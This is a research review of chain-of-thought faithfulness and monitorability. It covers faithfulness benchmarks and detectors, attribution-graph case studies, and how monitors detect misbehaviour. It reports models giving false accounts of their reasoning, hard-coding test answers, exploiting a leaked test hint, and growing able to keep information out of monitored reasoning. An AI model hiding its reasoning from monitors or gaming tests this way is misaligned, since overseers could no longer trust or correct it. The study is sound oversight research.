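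Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Although the autoencoders had the right number of features and the right average number active at a time, three of the four designs found only 7 to 9% of the true features. These three still captured 71% of the variation, because they found the most frequent features. The fourth design found 43% of the features, and 99.9% when all features were equally frequent. The failure is therefore not inherent in sparse autoencoders, and the researchers direct their criticism at the scores. A new design that clearly beats the random versions would have some evidence in its favour, but could still miss most of the features.

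### Human labels for written reasoning

For written reasoning, researchers have turned to human readers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *FaithCoT-Bench* from over 1,000 chains of thought, which four models wrote while answering questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. They accept that a model's internal reasoning can't be observed, but assume that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible signs.

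Two experts labelled each chain of thought independently, discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They found more than 300 unfaithful chains. About 42% of these seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, and 58% had steps with no real connection to the question or answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

Cohen's kappa for the two experts was 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the question set, but it was measured after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. It shows that two people can apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. A model can skip a step in its text because the step was easy, and a wrong or disjointed argument may accurately describe the model's computation. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against judging faithfulness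 by reading explanations.

Shen and colleagues then tested eleven detectors against the labels. The table gives some of their F1 scores, which combine the share of unfaithful chains that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, logic | Llama 3.1 8B, algebra | Gemini 2.5 Flash, logic | Gemini 2.5 Flash, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
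| Random guessing | 35.4 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 20.3 |
| Adding mistakes | 47.9 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 44.4 |
| Removing steps | 27.6 | 46.2 | 31.7 | 66.7 |
| Early answering | 48.6 | 53.3 | 43.8 | 63.2 |
| LLM judge, step by step | 59.4 | 70.3 | 42.5 | 36.7 |
| LLM judge, whole text | 77.7 | 67.8 | 54.7 | 42.5 |

LLM judges did best overall, though not on Gemini's biology answers. Their lead is hard to interpret because both the judges and the experts worked from the text, while the other tests measured the effects of changing it. Shen and colleagues leave the question of whether the visible signs match the model's actual decision process for later work. Several of the same researchers have since used the labels as the standard for a circuit-based detector (Shen, Tan and colleagues, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026).

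### Detectors that fail where the model is wrong

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, July 2026) examined what detectors of this kind pick up. It measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unfaithful chain a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

Knowing only whether the model's answer was wrong gave a score of 0.70, at least as good as any of the metrics they tested, though it isn't a usable detector because it requires the right answer. In the version of the data they analysed, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. They therefore split the data so that a detector could no longer succeed by picking out wrong answers.

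| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Number of steps not supported by earlier text | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Number of steps | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

No metric did detectably better than chance on wrong answers, although the samples were too small to rule out modest effects. The judge kept some of its ability on them. A classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations also reached 0.67 on that model's wrong answers, so those labels are not pure noise.

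The step-removal measure did worse than chance overall because it pointed in the wrong direction on right answers. It is the average change in the probability of the answer $a$ when researchers remove one of the $T$ steps from the chain of thought $C$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C_{\setminus i})\right|$$

If removing one of two steps lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, and removing the other lowers it to 0.5, the score is the average drop, 0.25. Among chains with right answers, those labelled faithful averaged 0.23 and those labelled unfaithful averaged 0.41, even though a high score is supposed to indicate faithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has actually solved a problem can solve it again without the missing step, whereas a justification for a predetermined answer no longer holds together without it.

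The measure may be sound despite disagreeing with the labels, because it tests causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the text), while the experts tried to judge whether the text described the decision. Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal without relying on human labels, in chains where a hint had changed a wrong answer to the right one and the reasoning did not mention the hint. However, the comparison chains came from problems the model had solved without a hint, so their answers could be expected to depend little on the text.

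The experts may also have known which answers were wrong and judged the reasoning behind them more harshly. Angdembay and colleagues consider this plausible but reply that the split between right and wrong answers looks the same with a simpler yes-or-no label. That label comes from the same experts, so it would have the same bias. Comparisons within each group are safer because the answers in a group are either all right or all wrong.

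The benchmark's documentation also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have reversed the two groups. The error has since been corrected. The labels also changed between versions. By the counts in Shen and colleagues' paper, 52% of the unfaithful chains ended in a wrong answer, not 69%.

Researchers can make more examples, but the easiest method may produce the wrong kind. Angdembay and colleagues told models to justify a given answer and trained classifiers to recognise the resulting activations. The classifiers worked well on such examples but failed on the chains the experts had labelled. Classifiers trained on unmentioned hints did somewhat better, with an average score of 0.62 across layers on Llama's wrong answers.

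### Editing what the model knows

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava present a benchmark that avoids human labels. For example, one copy of a model is edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both should answer no to "Is Paris the capital of France?" For the first copy, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is the faithful explanation, and the same sentence with London is unfaithful. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher.

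The researchers made most of the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. In the counting task, a model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". An edited copy that classifies the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture still answers two, but for a different reason. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the faithful explanation scored higher. CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation.

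| Measure | Facts, Qwen 2.5 7B | Facts, Gemma 2 9B | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 75 | 42 | 47 | 29 | 49 | 47 |
| Filler tokens | 82 | 28 | 43 | 27 | 52 | 47 |
| Adding mistakes | 49 | 41 | 58 | 42 | 44 | 55 |
| Paraphrasing | 56 | 56 | 61 | 58 | 51 | 54 |
| CC-SHAP | 56 | 60 | 54 | 51 | 49 | 54 |

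No measure reliably beat the 50% baseline. The filler test was the best for Qwen on facts and the worst for Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, but its margin was always small. No measure was significantly better than chance on questions that took several steps.

Measures that give only a yes-or-no verdict scored close to zero, but this exaggerates their weakness, because the benchmark counts a tie as a failure and two explanations often receive the same verdict. When the filler test was scored as yes or no, Qwen's result on facts fell from 82% to 1%. The 50% baseline is a fair comparison only for measures that rarely produce ties.

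The benchmark also depends on the edits taking effect. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited models assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. For the facts, they nearly always did. In a fourth task, on analogies between capitals and countries, they did so less than half the time, so the "faithful" explanations there may not have been faithful. Even when an edit succeeds, a model edited to treat Berlin as the capital might answer no for another reason. Because the researchers wrote explanations that mention the edit, the benchmark does not test whether a measure can detect when a model's own reasoning omits it.

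### Two similar steps with different effects

Resampling tests a model's own reasoning without editing it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, published in September 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues measure how much each step changes the chance of the final answer:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from the text so far, $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability once step $a$ is added to $s$. The researchers estimate each by having the model write 50 continuations and counting how many end in that answer.

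In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and decided to check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look alike, but the first had no effect on the chance of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a sign error in that point's position.

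Such steps are rare. Du and colleagues tested judges on mathematical solutions in which about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. The judges, which were versions of Qwen, read the solutions and estimated the effect of every step. The researchers scored each judge on how well it ranked the important steps above the rest. Random ranking scores about 0.02. A perfect judge would not score 1, because the measured effects are estimates. Comparing one half of the samples with the other gave a realistic ceiling of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, and the best untrained judge scored about one-ninth of that.

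Training helped mostly on solutions with wrong answers, where trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half of the ceiling. On solutions with right answers they scored only 0.07 to 0.10. The steps they were most confident about, the top 0.5%, were important in only 8 to 16% of cases in right solutions, compared with 55 to 60% in wrong ones. Part of that gap may come from an easy clue, because the important step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer.

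A necessary step can have almost no measured effect. When a model works out 17 × 6, the line "7 × 6 = 42" may be essential to the written calculation, but if the model would write an equivalent line in nearly every continuation, the line's effect on the chance of reaching 102 is about zero. A step with a large effect may still misdescribe the model's computation, since a false reason can steer a model towards an answer. Resampling is therefore a good standard for claims about which steps moved the model towards its answer, but it can't test whether those steps describe how the model computed it.

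### What readers' labels can support

Many studies treat labels made by reading the text as records of what happened inside the model. But a reader can see only that the two self-checking steps are both attempts to find a mistake, not which one mattered, and a second reader with the same text couldn't tell either. LLM judges have the same limitation, and they can disagree even on simpler questions. Young found that three classifiers gave different rates for how often the same reasoning acknowledged a hint.

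Judges can look much better when they are graded against another reader's opinion. Angdembay and colleagues' judge did best on right answers, where Du and colleagues' trained models did worst. The studies used different models and questions and measured different properties, so the contrast is only suggestive. But we would expect it if the judge had learned to recognise reasoning that looks unfaithful to people rather than reasoning that is actually unfaithful.

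A detector trained on such labels would miss unfaithful reasoning that reads well. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered an algebra problem with E. When the user suggested B, which was correct, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and did not mention the suggestion. A reader would find nothing wrong with the derivation, but the model may have chosen B because of the suggestion. It may also have solved the problem itself, since with random sampling it solved 59% of such problems on another attempt without a hint. Telling which happened would take repeated runs with and without the suggestion.

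Human labels are still the right standard for properties of the text itself, such as whether it contradicts itself, skips a step or mentions the professor. Researchers can also use them to choose which chains of thought to examine first. When a label is meant to identify what caused the answer, researchers need to check at least a sample of the labels by intervening on the model, and to report how often the labels match the results.

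## The two fields on the same behaviour

For a few answers, researchers have both the model's own account of how it reached them and evidence from its activations. The best-known cases come from the study in which Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace the Dallas prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the same method to check what the model wrote about its own calculations.

### Five answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku

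| Task | The model's account | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | It took the square root | It took the square root of 64 |
| Find the cosine of 23,423 | It used a calculator | No sign of a calculation, so it probably guessed |
| Find the same cosine, after the user suggests that the final answer is 4 | The cosine is 0.8, and multiplying by 5 gives 4 | It divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |
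| Add 36 and 59 | It added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens | One route estimated the sum while another found the last digit |
| Choose one more symptom to ask a pregnant patient about | The case suggests pre-eclampsia | Features for pre-eclampsia led to the answer |

In the third case, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand. The model's 0.8 is wrong (the cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians), but it leads exactly to the user's 4. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new number. In the square root case, the model found the right value whatever the user suggested.

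A hint test would have led to the same conclusion about both chains of thought, because changing the user's number requires no access to activations. The attribution graph also showed the mechanism, a division that started from the answer. It couldn't show why the model adopted the suggestion, because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed.

The evidence that the model guessed is weaker. The model had no calculator, so its statement was false whatever the graph contained. But the claim that it guessed depends on finding no calculation in a graph that leaves a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues accept that the model may have done some computation they could not see. For example, it might have favoured values near 1 or −1, which are the most common cosines of random numbers.

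In the addition case, the model explained its method only after answering, when the user asked how it had got 95, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. In the graph, one route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model's explanation is partly right, since it did add 6 and 9, but it got the tens digit from an estimate of the whole sum, not by carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

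The researchers also tested the memorised fact in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The same feature is active when the model predicts the citation's year, which it can calculate by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

The medical case shows that an explanation the model gives after its answer can also be right. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. The model recommended asking about visual disturbances, then wrote that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia, but features representing it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of the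 other diagnosis the model had represented.

These cases can't show how often the model's written reasoning misdescribes its computation, because Lindsey and colleagues chose them from the prompts on which their method worked. They call the cases "existence proofs" and a biased sample. They also had a clear guess about what they would find in the written reasoning before they looked, and they describe the example with the suggested answer as somewhat artificial. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, cites the study as finding that the model "routinely" produces reasoning that does not match its computation, but the study did not measure how often this happens.

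### Comparing accounts with activations at scale

A rate requires a method that works on whole sets of questions. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, built one for questions with a single intermediate step, such as the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A Gemma 2 model answers "Sweden" and then justifies its answer.
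2. A second model extracts the intermediate step from the justification, in this case Ingmar Bergman.
3. The researchers take the activations at the last token of "Persona" from seven layers. They insert each into a new prompt in place of a word and have Gemma describe it.
4. They count the justification as faithful if any of the seven descriptions mentions Bergman.

By this test, 22.8% of justifications were faithful for the model with 2 billion parameters and 23.6% for the one with 9 billion. Bhan and colleagues also report that, for about 40% of right answers, the model acted as an "explainer parrot", naming the correct intermediate step although the descriptions did not contain it. That figure is doubtful because the five categories should cover every right answer, but their percentages add up to 71.8% for the smaller model and 104% for the larger one.

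The low rates may reflect gaps in the descriptions. When the larger model answered correctly, its descriptions contained the correct intermediate step only 28.6% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases the justification named that step too. The researchers found no correct answer from either model where the descriptions contained the correct step but the justification named a different step that was absent from them. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the method found nothing, not because it found a rival account. Bhan and colleagues warn that they may have read too small a part of the model, and they classify their measure as a test of consistency rather than of true faithfulness. They also did not intervene to check whether the model used the steps they found.

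The detector that Shen and colleagues published in May 2026 compares whole chains of thought with circuits. For each sentence, it picks a few informative tokens, makes an attribution graph for them, and compresses the graph into a list of numbers. It makes a second list by averaging the model's activations over the sentence. It then builds two networks of the chain's sentences, one from each kind of list, and measures the distance $s$ between them. A large distance is supposed to indicate unfaithful reasoning.

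Human labels determine what counts as a large distance. The detector learns by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[(1-y_n)\,s_n + y_n\max(0,\,m-s_n)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of chains, $y_n$ is 1 if experts labelled chain $n$ unfaithful and 0 if they labelled it faithful, and $m$ is the distance that unfaithful chains should reach. If $m$ is 1, an unfaithful chain at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the sum, so training pushes its two networks further apart. The labels come from the readers who annotated FaithCoT-Bench, so the detector learns which internal patterns accompany reasoning that readers distrust.

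For Llama 3.1 8B, Shen and colleagues report that their detector had the best results on all four question sets, with F1 scores from 60.8 on logic to 79.7 on biology. The closest competitor on logic scored 59.4, but their comparison left out the LLM judge that reads the whole text, which scored 77.7 on Llama's logic answers when the benchmark first appeared. The detector also transferred unevenly between subjects. It did as well on logic after training on biology as after training on logic, but its F1 score fell by more than half in most transfers to or from algebra. A general measure of the gap between text and computation should not depend so much on the subject.

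In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave two Pythia models school maths problems, either alone or after three problems solved step by step. They then copied sparse autoencoder features from the run with worked solutions into the run without them. This made the right answer more probable in the model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the model with 70 million, it had no reliable effect or made the right answer less probable.

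Chen and colleagues' experiment does not test their conclusion that step-by-step prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. They copied features from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could be checked for faithfulness. The worked solutions could also have helped just by showing what an answer looks like. Randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs, so the experiment also does not identify which information mattered.

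### A test that changes the mechanism

Studies of this kind assume that an intervention reveals how a model works when nobody intervenes. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found a case where this assumption fails. They studied how OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B adds three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546.

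The researchers changed one number in the text, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30", and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. Across five steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it just had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered one only about half the time. Such results are usually taken to mean that the model often did not need its written steps.

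After the change, they let the model continue freely. People and an LLM judge each labelled what it did.

| What the model did after the altered step | People (60 chains) | LLM judge (3,072 chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
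| Reasoned with the error but gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one chain of the last kind, the model's steps led to 601, but it gave the correct sum, 901. Kang and colleagues treat the last two rows as justification of an answer the model already had. The first row is ambiguous, because a model might detect an error by checking the calculation or by comparing the result with an answer it already had.

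The corrections suggested that the model detects an altered number and stops using it. Kang and colleagues tested this by fixing the model's attention patterns, which determine where each position takes information from, focusing on the step that adds the tens. The model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time when attention was free to change, and 73.3% of the time when the patterns came from unaltered runs on other problems. With patterns from altered runs, the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the patterns does not by itself make the model follow the number.

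The text edit therefore seems to have understated how much the model ordinarily relies on this step. But the 73.3% figure doesn't directly measure ordinary runs either, because borrowed attention patterns may make the model use a number it otherwise wouldn't. The effect was weaker for most other steps, and a model can easily have a second way to get the answer in simple addition.

When researchers disable the usual name mover heads, backup heads also take over, but they do the same job. In GPT-OSS-20B, a single wrong digit can trigger the switch, which changes whether the written steps are a true account.

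### Is written reasoning an explanation?

The position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, which first appeared in 2025, combines evidence from both fields in one argument. Its conclusion is narrower than its title: written reasoning is not enough to make a model interpretable unless someone verifies it. The argument of the 2025 version has four premises:

1. Reasoning is a faithful explanation only if it is sound, its steps affect the conclusion, and it discloses all the relevant causes.
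2. Models' written reasoning often fails these requirements.
3. The failures have a structural cause, because a transformer computes along many routes at once and a text can describe only one.
4. People rely on written reasoning as an explanation anyway.

The requirements have since become looser. The 2025 version required faithful text to state every relevant internal step. The November 2026 version defines a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction, which must include the causally important computations but may omit others. It also acknowledges that a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound, although it still lists soundness among the properties it calls jointly necessary.

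The paper's test for irrelevant steps is difficult to apply. It counts a step as irrelevant if replacing the step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. Many of GPT-OSS-20B's additions would count as irrelevant, even though the model may use the written numbers when nobody alters them.

The evidence for the second premise includes hint tests, the cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and errors that models correct without saying so. In one such correction, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. The November version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* ranks these failures by what a reader can still learn. It calls reasoning that hides the influence of a hint "actively misleading", silent correction partially useful, and unmentioned shortcuts "lossy, not false".

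It puts the addition case in the last group, where it doesn't fit well. The model's explanation leaves out its estimate of the sum, but it also describes carrying a 1, which is false if the graph is right. The 2025 version overstated the evidence about the suggested answer by claiming that the written steps had little effect on the final answer. Lindsey and colleagues had traced where the 0.8 came from, but not what effect it had afterwards. The November version describes the case correctly.

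The third premise has drawn the most direct reply. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any short text has to compress the computation. If so, leaving out some routes does not by itself make the text false. The 2025 paper's own example supports them. When a model divides 24 by 3, it may remember the answer, recognise the 8 times table and carry out a division, all in parallel. The statement "3 times 8 is 24" would then be true of one route and omit the others, so parallel computation is a reason to expect explanations to be incomplete rather than false.

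If omitting some routes disqualified a text as an explanation, it would disqualify a circuit too. Researchers prune attribution graphs to make them readable, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The November version concedes much of this point, since it no longer requires an explanation to include every computation, but it says that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. Compression doesn't excuse the invented calculator, which is a fabrication rather than an omission.

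Another reply is that the text is part of the computation. The 2025 paper presents this as an alternative view, in which the reasoning is "a human-legible trace of model computation". The structural premise describes what happens within one run of the network, but the runs themselves happen in sequence. When a model cannot solve a problem without writing, some of the computation has to pass through the text.

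This reply is convincing for long calculations but doesn't apply to the sum of 36 and 59, where the model wrote nothing before it answered. It also supports only causal faithfulness. The 0.8 that the model wrote may well have led it to 4, even though it got the 0.8 from the 4. The paper's response is that a model may rely on its written text for one task but not for another, so researchers should test faithfulness on each task.

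For the fourth premise, the paper analyses 1,000 recent papers that involve chains of thought. In the 2025 version, 244 of these were counted as treating chains of thought as a means of interpretability. The November version used GPT-4o to sort the papers into five levels and found 217 whose methods or safety claims depend on the reasoning being a true account, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. For autonomous systems, the first count was 17 of 27 papers and the second was 14 of 37, so the figures for individual fields depend heavily on the classification. The counts show that researchers rely on written reasoning, but not how often this has led them to a wrong conclusion.

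### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the conflict arises because the two fields explain outputs of different lengths. An attribution graph covers one token, while a chain of thought may cover hundreds. If a model solves 17 × 6 in writing by adding 60 and 42, a graph for the token "42" might show a memorised fact and an estimate working in parallel. The written account would still be right about how the model got from the question to 102. Even if every written step is right, a hint could have determined which method the model chose, and a graph for a single token might miss that.

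The fields also use different vocabularies, since a circuit identifies parts of a network while written reasoning usually gives reasons. Kang and colleagues distinguish causing an answer from justifying it. For example, a person who remembers that 4 + 7 is 11 can write out steps that justify the answer without having used them to reach it. The two kinds of account conflict only if the reasons imply something about the parts. "I added the numbers" implies very little about them, but "I carried the 1" implies that some internal state represented the carry and affected the tens digit.

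How each field selects its cases adds to the conflict. Interpretability researchers publish the prompts they managed to trace, and hint tests count only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Neither set of results is an average over ordinary use, so a striking graph combined with a low rate of mentioning hints does not show that most written reasoning is invented.

The last source of conflict is the use of circuits as the standard for judging texts. When a graph and a text disagree, the graph is not necessarily right, even though it comes from inside the model. Different circuits can pass the same tests, and a graph describes a replacement model until interventions confirm that it applies to the original. How much weight a graph deserves depends on the finding. Several interventions support the claim that the model worked back from 4, but the claim that it guessed the cosine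 depends on a tool finding nothing, as do most of the failures that Bhan and colleagues counted.

Experiments can address some of these disputes. If Claude 3.5 Haiku carries a 1 when it adds 36 and 59, an interchange intervention that sets the carry to 0 should change the answer from 95 to 85. Failure to produce this change would count against the schoolbook account but not refute it, as with the searches for a carried 1 in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

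Researchers could also estimate how often written accounts are false by choosing prompts at random and reporting the ones they cannot trace. Suppose they choose 100 answers, can trace only 25, and find 5 false accounts among those. The true share in the sample could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, because any of the 75 untraced accounts might be false. Researchers could narrow that range by improving their tracing, but not by adding case studies chosen for their clarity.

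It is harder to establish whether a model uses a written step in ordinary runs, because every intervention disturbs the run. Editing the text, fixing the attention patterns, and resampling the reasoning without editing it disturb the run in different ways and have different weaknesses, so a result that all three support would be more credible than a result from one alone.

No experiment can determine how much detail an explanation should contain. "I added the ones digits and then worked out the tens" is close to the routes that Lindsey and colleagues found, and may be enough for a user who wants to check the sum. An engineer who wants to know why the model gets other sums wrong would need the explanation to include the estimate and the memorised fact.

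## Usefulness for oversight as a standard

How much detail an explanation needs depends on what it will be used for. Some researchers would judge explanations mainly by their usefulness, so that a good explanation is one that lets people find or fix a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a small example. In one test, the model had to predict which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, and the researchers had not told it that exactly one would. Records of the model's work showed that some versions had inferred this from a name in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly because of this discovery. The researchers could find the problem without knowing how the model chose among the proteins or whether the records were complete.

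### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect specified properties of a model's behaviour from what it can observe, such as the chain of thought. The overseer may be a person or another model, called a monitor. Monitorability depends on what the overseer is looking for, unlike faithfulness, which compares an explanation with the process behind an output.

An inaccurate explanation can still reveal a problem. Suppose a coding model writes that it will make the program return the three answers that the tests check, because the user's instructions allow shortcuts. If the model takes the same shortcut when researchers delete those instructions, its stated reason is false, but anyone who reads the explanation still learns that the program's answers are hard-coded.

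An accurate account can also omit what the overseer wants to know. Suppose a model repairs a program and correctly describes how it found the bug, but an auditor wants to know whether the model suspected it was being tested. If it did, but the suspicion played no part in the repair, a faithful account of the repair can leave the suspicion out.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and other organisations, defended monitoring on these practical grounds. The researchers accepted that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and recommended it alongside other safety methods. They also warned that monitorability might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

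### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The paper on these tests, *Monitoring Monitorability*, uses three kinds, and in each the researchers can determine the right answer without reading the model's reasoning.

| Kind of test | What the researchers know | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | How a change to the prompt, such as an added hint, affected the answer | Whether the change influenced the model |
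| Process | Which methods can solve the problem | Whether the model used one of them |
| Outcome property | Whether the output has some property, such as code that cheats its tests | Whether the output has that property |

The intervention tests resemble hint tests, but the model does not have to acknowledge the hint. The monitor may infer the hint's influence from any clue in the text, as METR's detector did.

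OpenAI scores a monitor by g-mean², the square of the geometric mean that Hase and Potts used:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the monitor's recall, and the true negative rate (TNR) is its specificity. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the property and clears 90% of those without it scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags each case at random with 50% probability scores 0.25.

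Random switching can distort the intervention tests, as it does hint tests. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets along with cross-fit filtering, which makes the estimates less sensitive to questions where noise dominates. Researchers select questions using one part of the data and compute the score using another, so a lucky run cannot both get a question selected and raise its score.

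The result also depends on what information the monitor has. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes three monitors that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The first received the inputs and the chain of thought, the second received the inputs, outputs and actions, and a full-context monitor received both the chain of thought and the actions. Measuring what the reasoning contributes requires comparing the full-context monitor with the second. If both catch 95% of destructive commands, the chain of thought does not improve detection of those commands, however faithful it is.

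*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that asking a model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the model's reasoning in response, also improves detection. This reasoning is useful even though it comes after the behaviour being monitored and so could not have caused it.

### Two proxies for monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two quantities that may indicate how monitorable a model's reasoning will be. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without writing a chain of thought. Controllability is how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought looks like. A model that can do more without a chain of thought has to reveal less in it, and a model that can shape its chain of thought might be able to keep information out of it.

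OpenAI found that no-CoT capability improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both quantities "imperfect proxies" but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and no-CoT capability and asks all leading developers to publish their figures. Developers can't easily avoid this effect, because lowering perplexity is a basic aim of training.

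The proxies are imperfect partly because they measure abilities, and a model may have an ability without using it. The controllability test in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* contains over 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary problem with an instruction such as writing the reasoning only in lower-case letters. OpenAI says an ideal test would instead study models that naturally pursue bad goals and see whether they can keep these goals out of their reasoning. A model might be good at writing in lower-case letters but bad at hiding its goals, or the reverse.

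The effect of training on controllability has also changed. When OpenAI published the test in March 2026, none of 13 reasoning models followed the instructions more than 15.4% of the time, and one small open model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Six months later, OpenAI researchers found that Astra's controllability had increased during reinforcement learning. Researchers also cannot get a warning from a proxy that does not exist yet. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test had not yet been published.

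### Reasoning that models no longer write down

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company says Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the system card gives controllability scores of 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

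Astra also writes less, which leaves a monitor with less to read, but this does not explain the whole decline. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports, quoting the system card, that the full-context monitor did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths. Astra's text was therefore usually less informative than Sol's text of the same length.

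The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how long a person would need for the maths problems that each model can solve without a chain of thought. Astra's figure was by far the highest of any GPT model. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts it at about 30 minutes, while its author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

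Anthropic has observed a similar change in its own models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning in the chain of thought.

Just before Astra's release, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built it with recurrent depth, a technique in which activations pass through some layers more than once before the model produces a token. For example, a network with 60 layers that runs 20 of them a second time performs 80 layers' worth of steps per token. This lets it complete a longer chain of dependent steps before it outputs anything. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains the worry that developers will extend this technique until models do nearly all their reasoning in activations.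 Researchers call such reasoning "neuralese".

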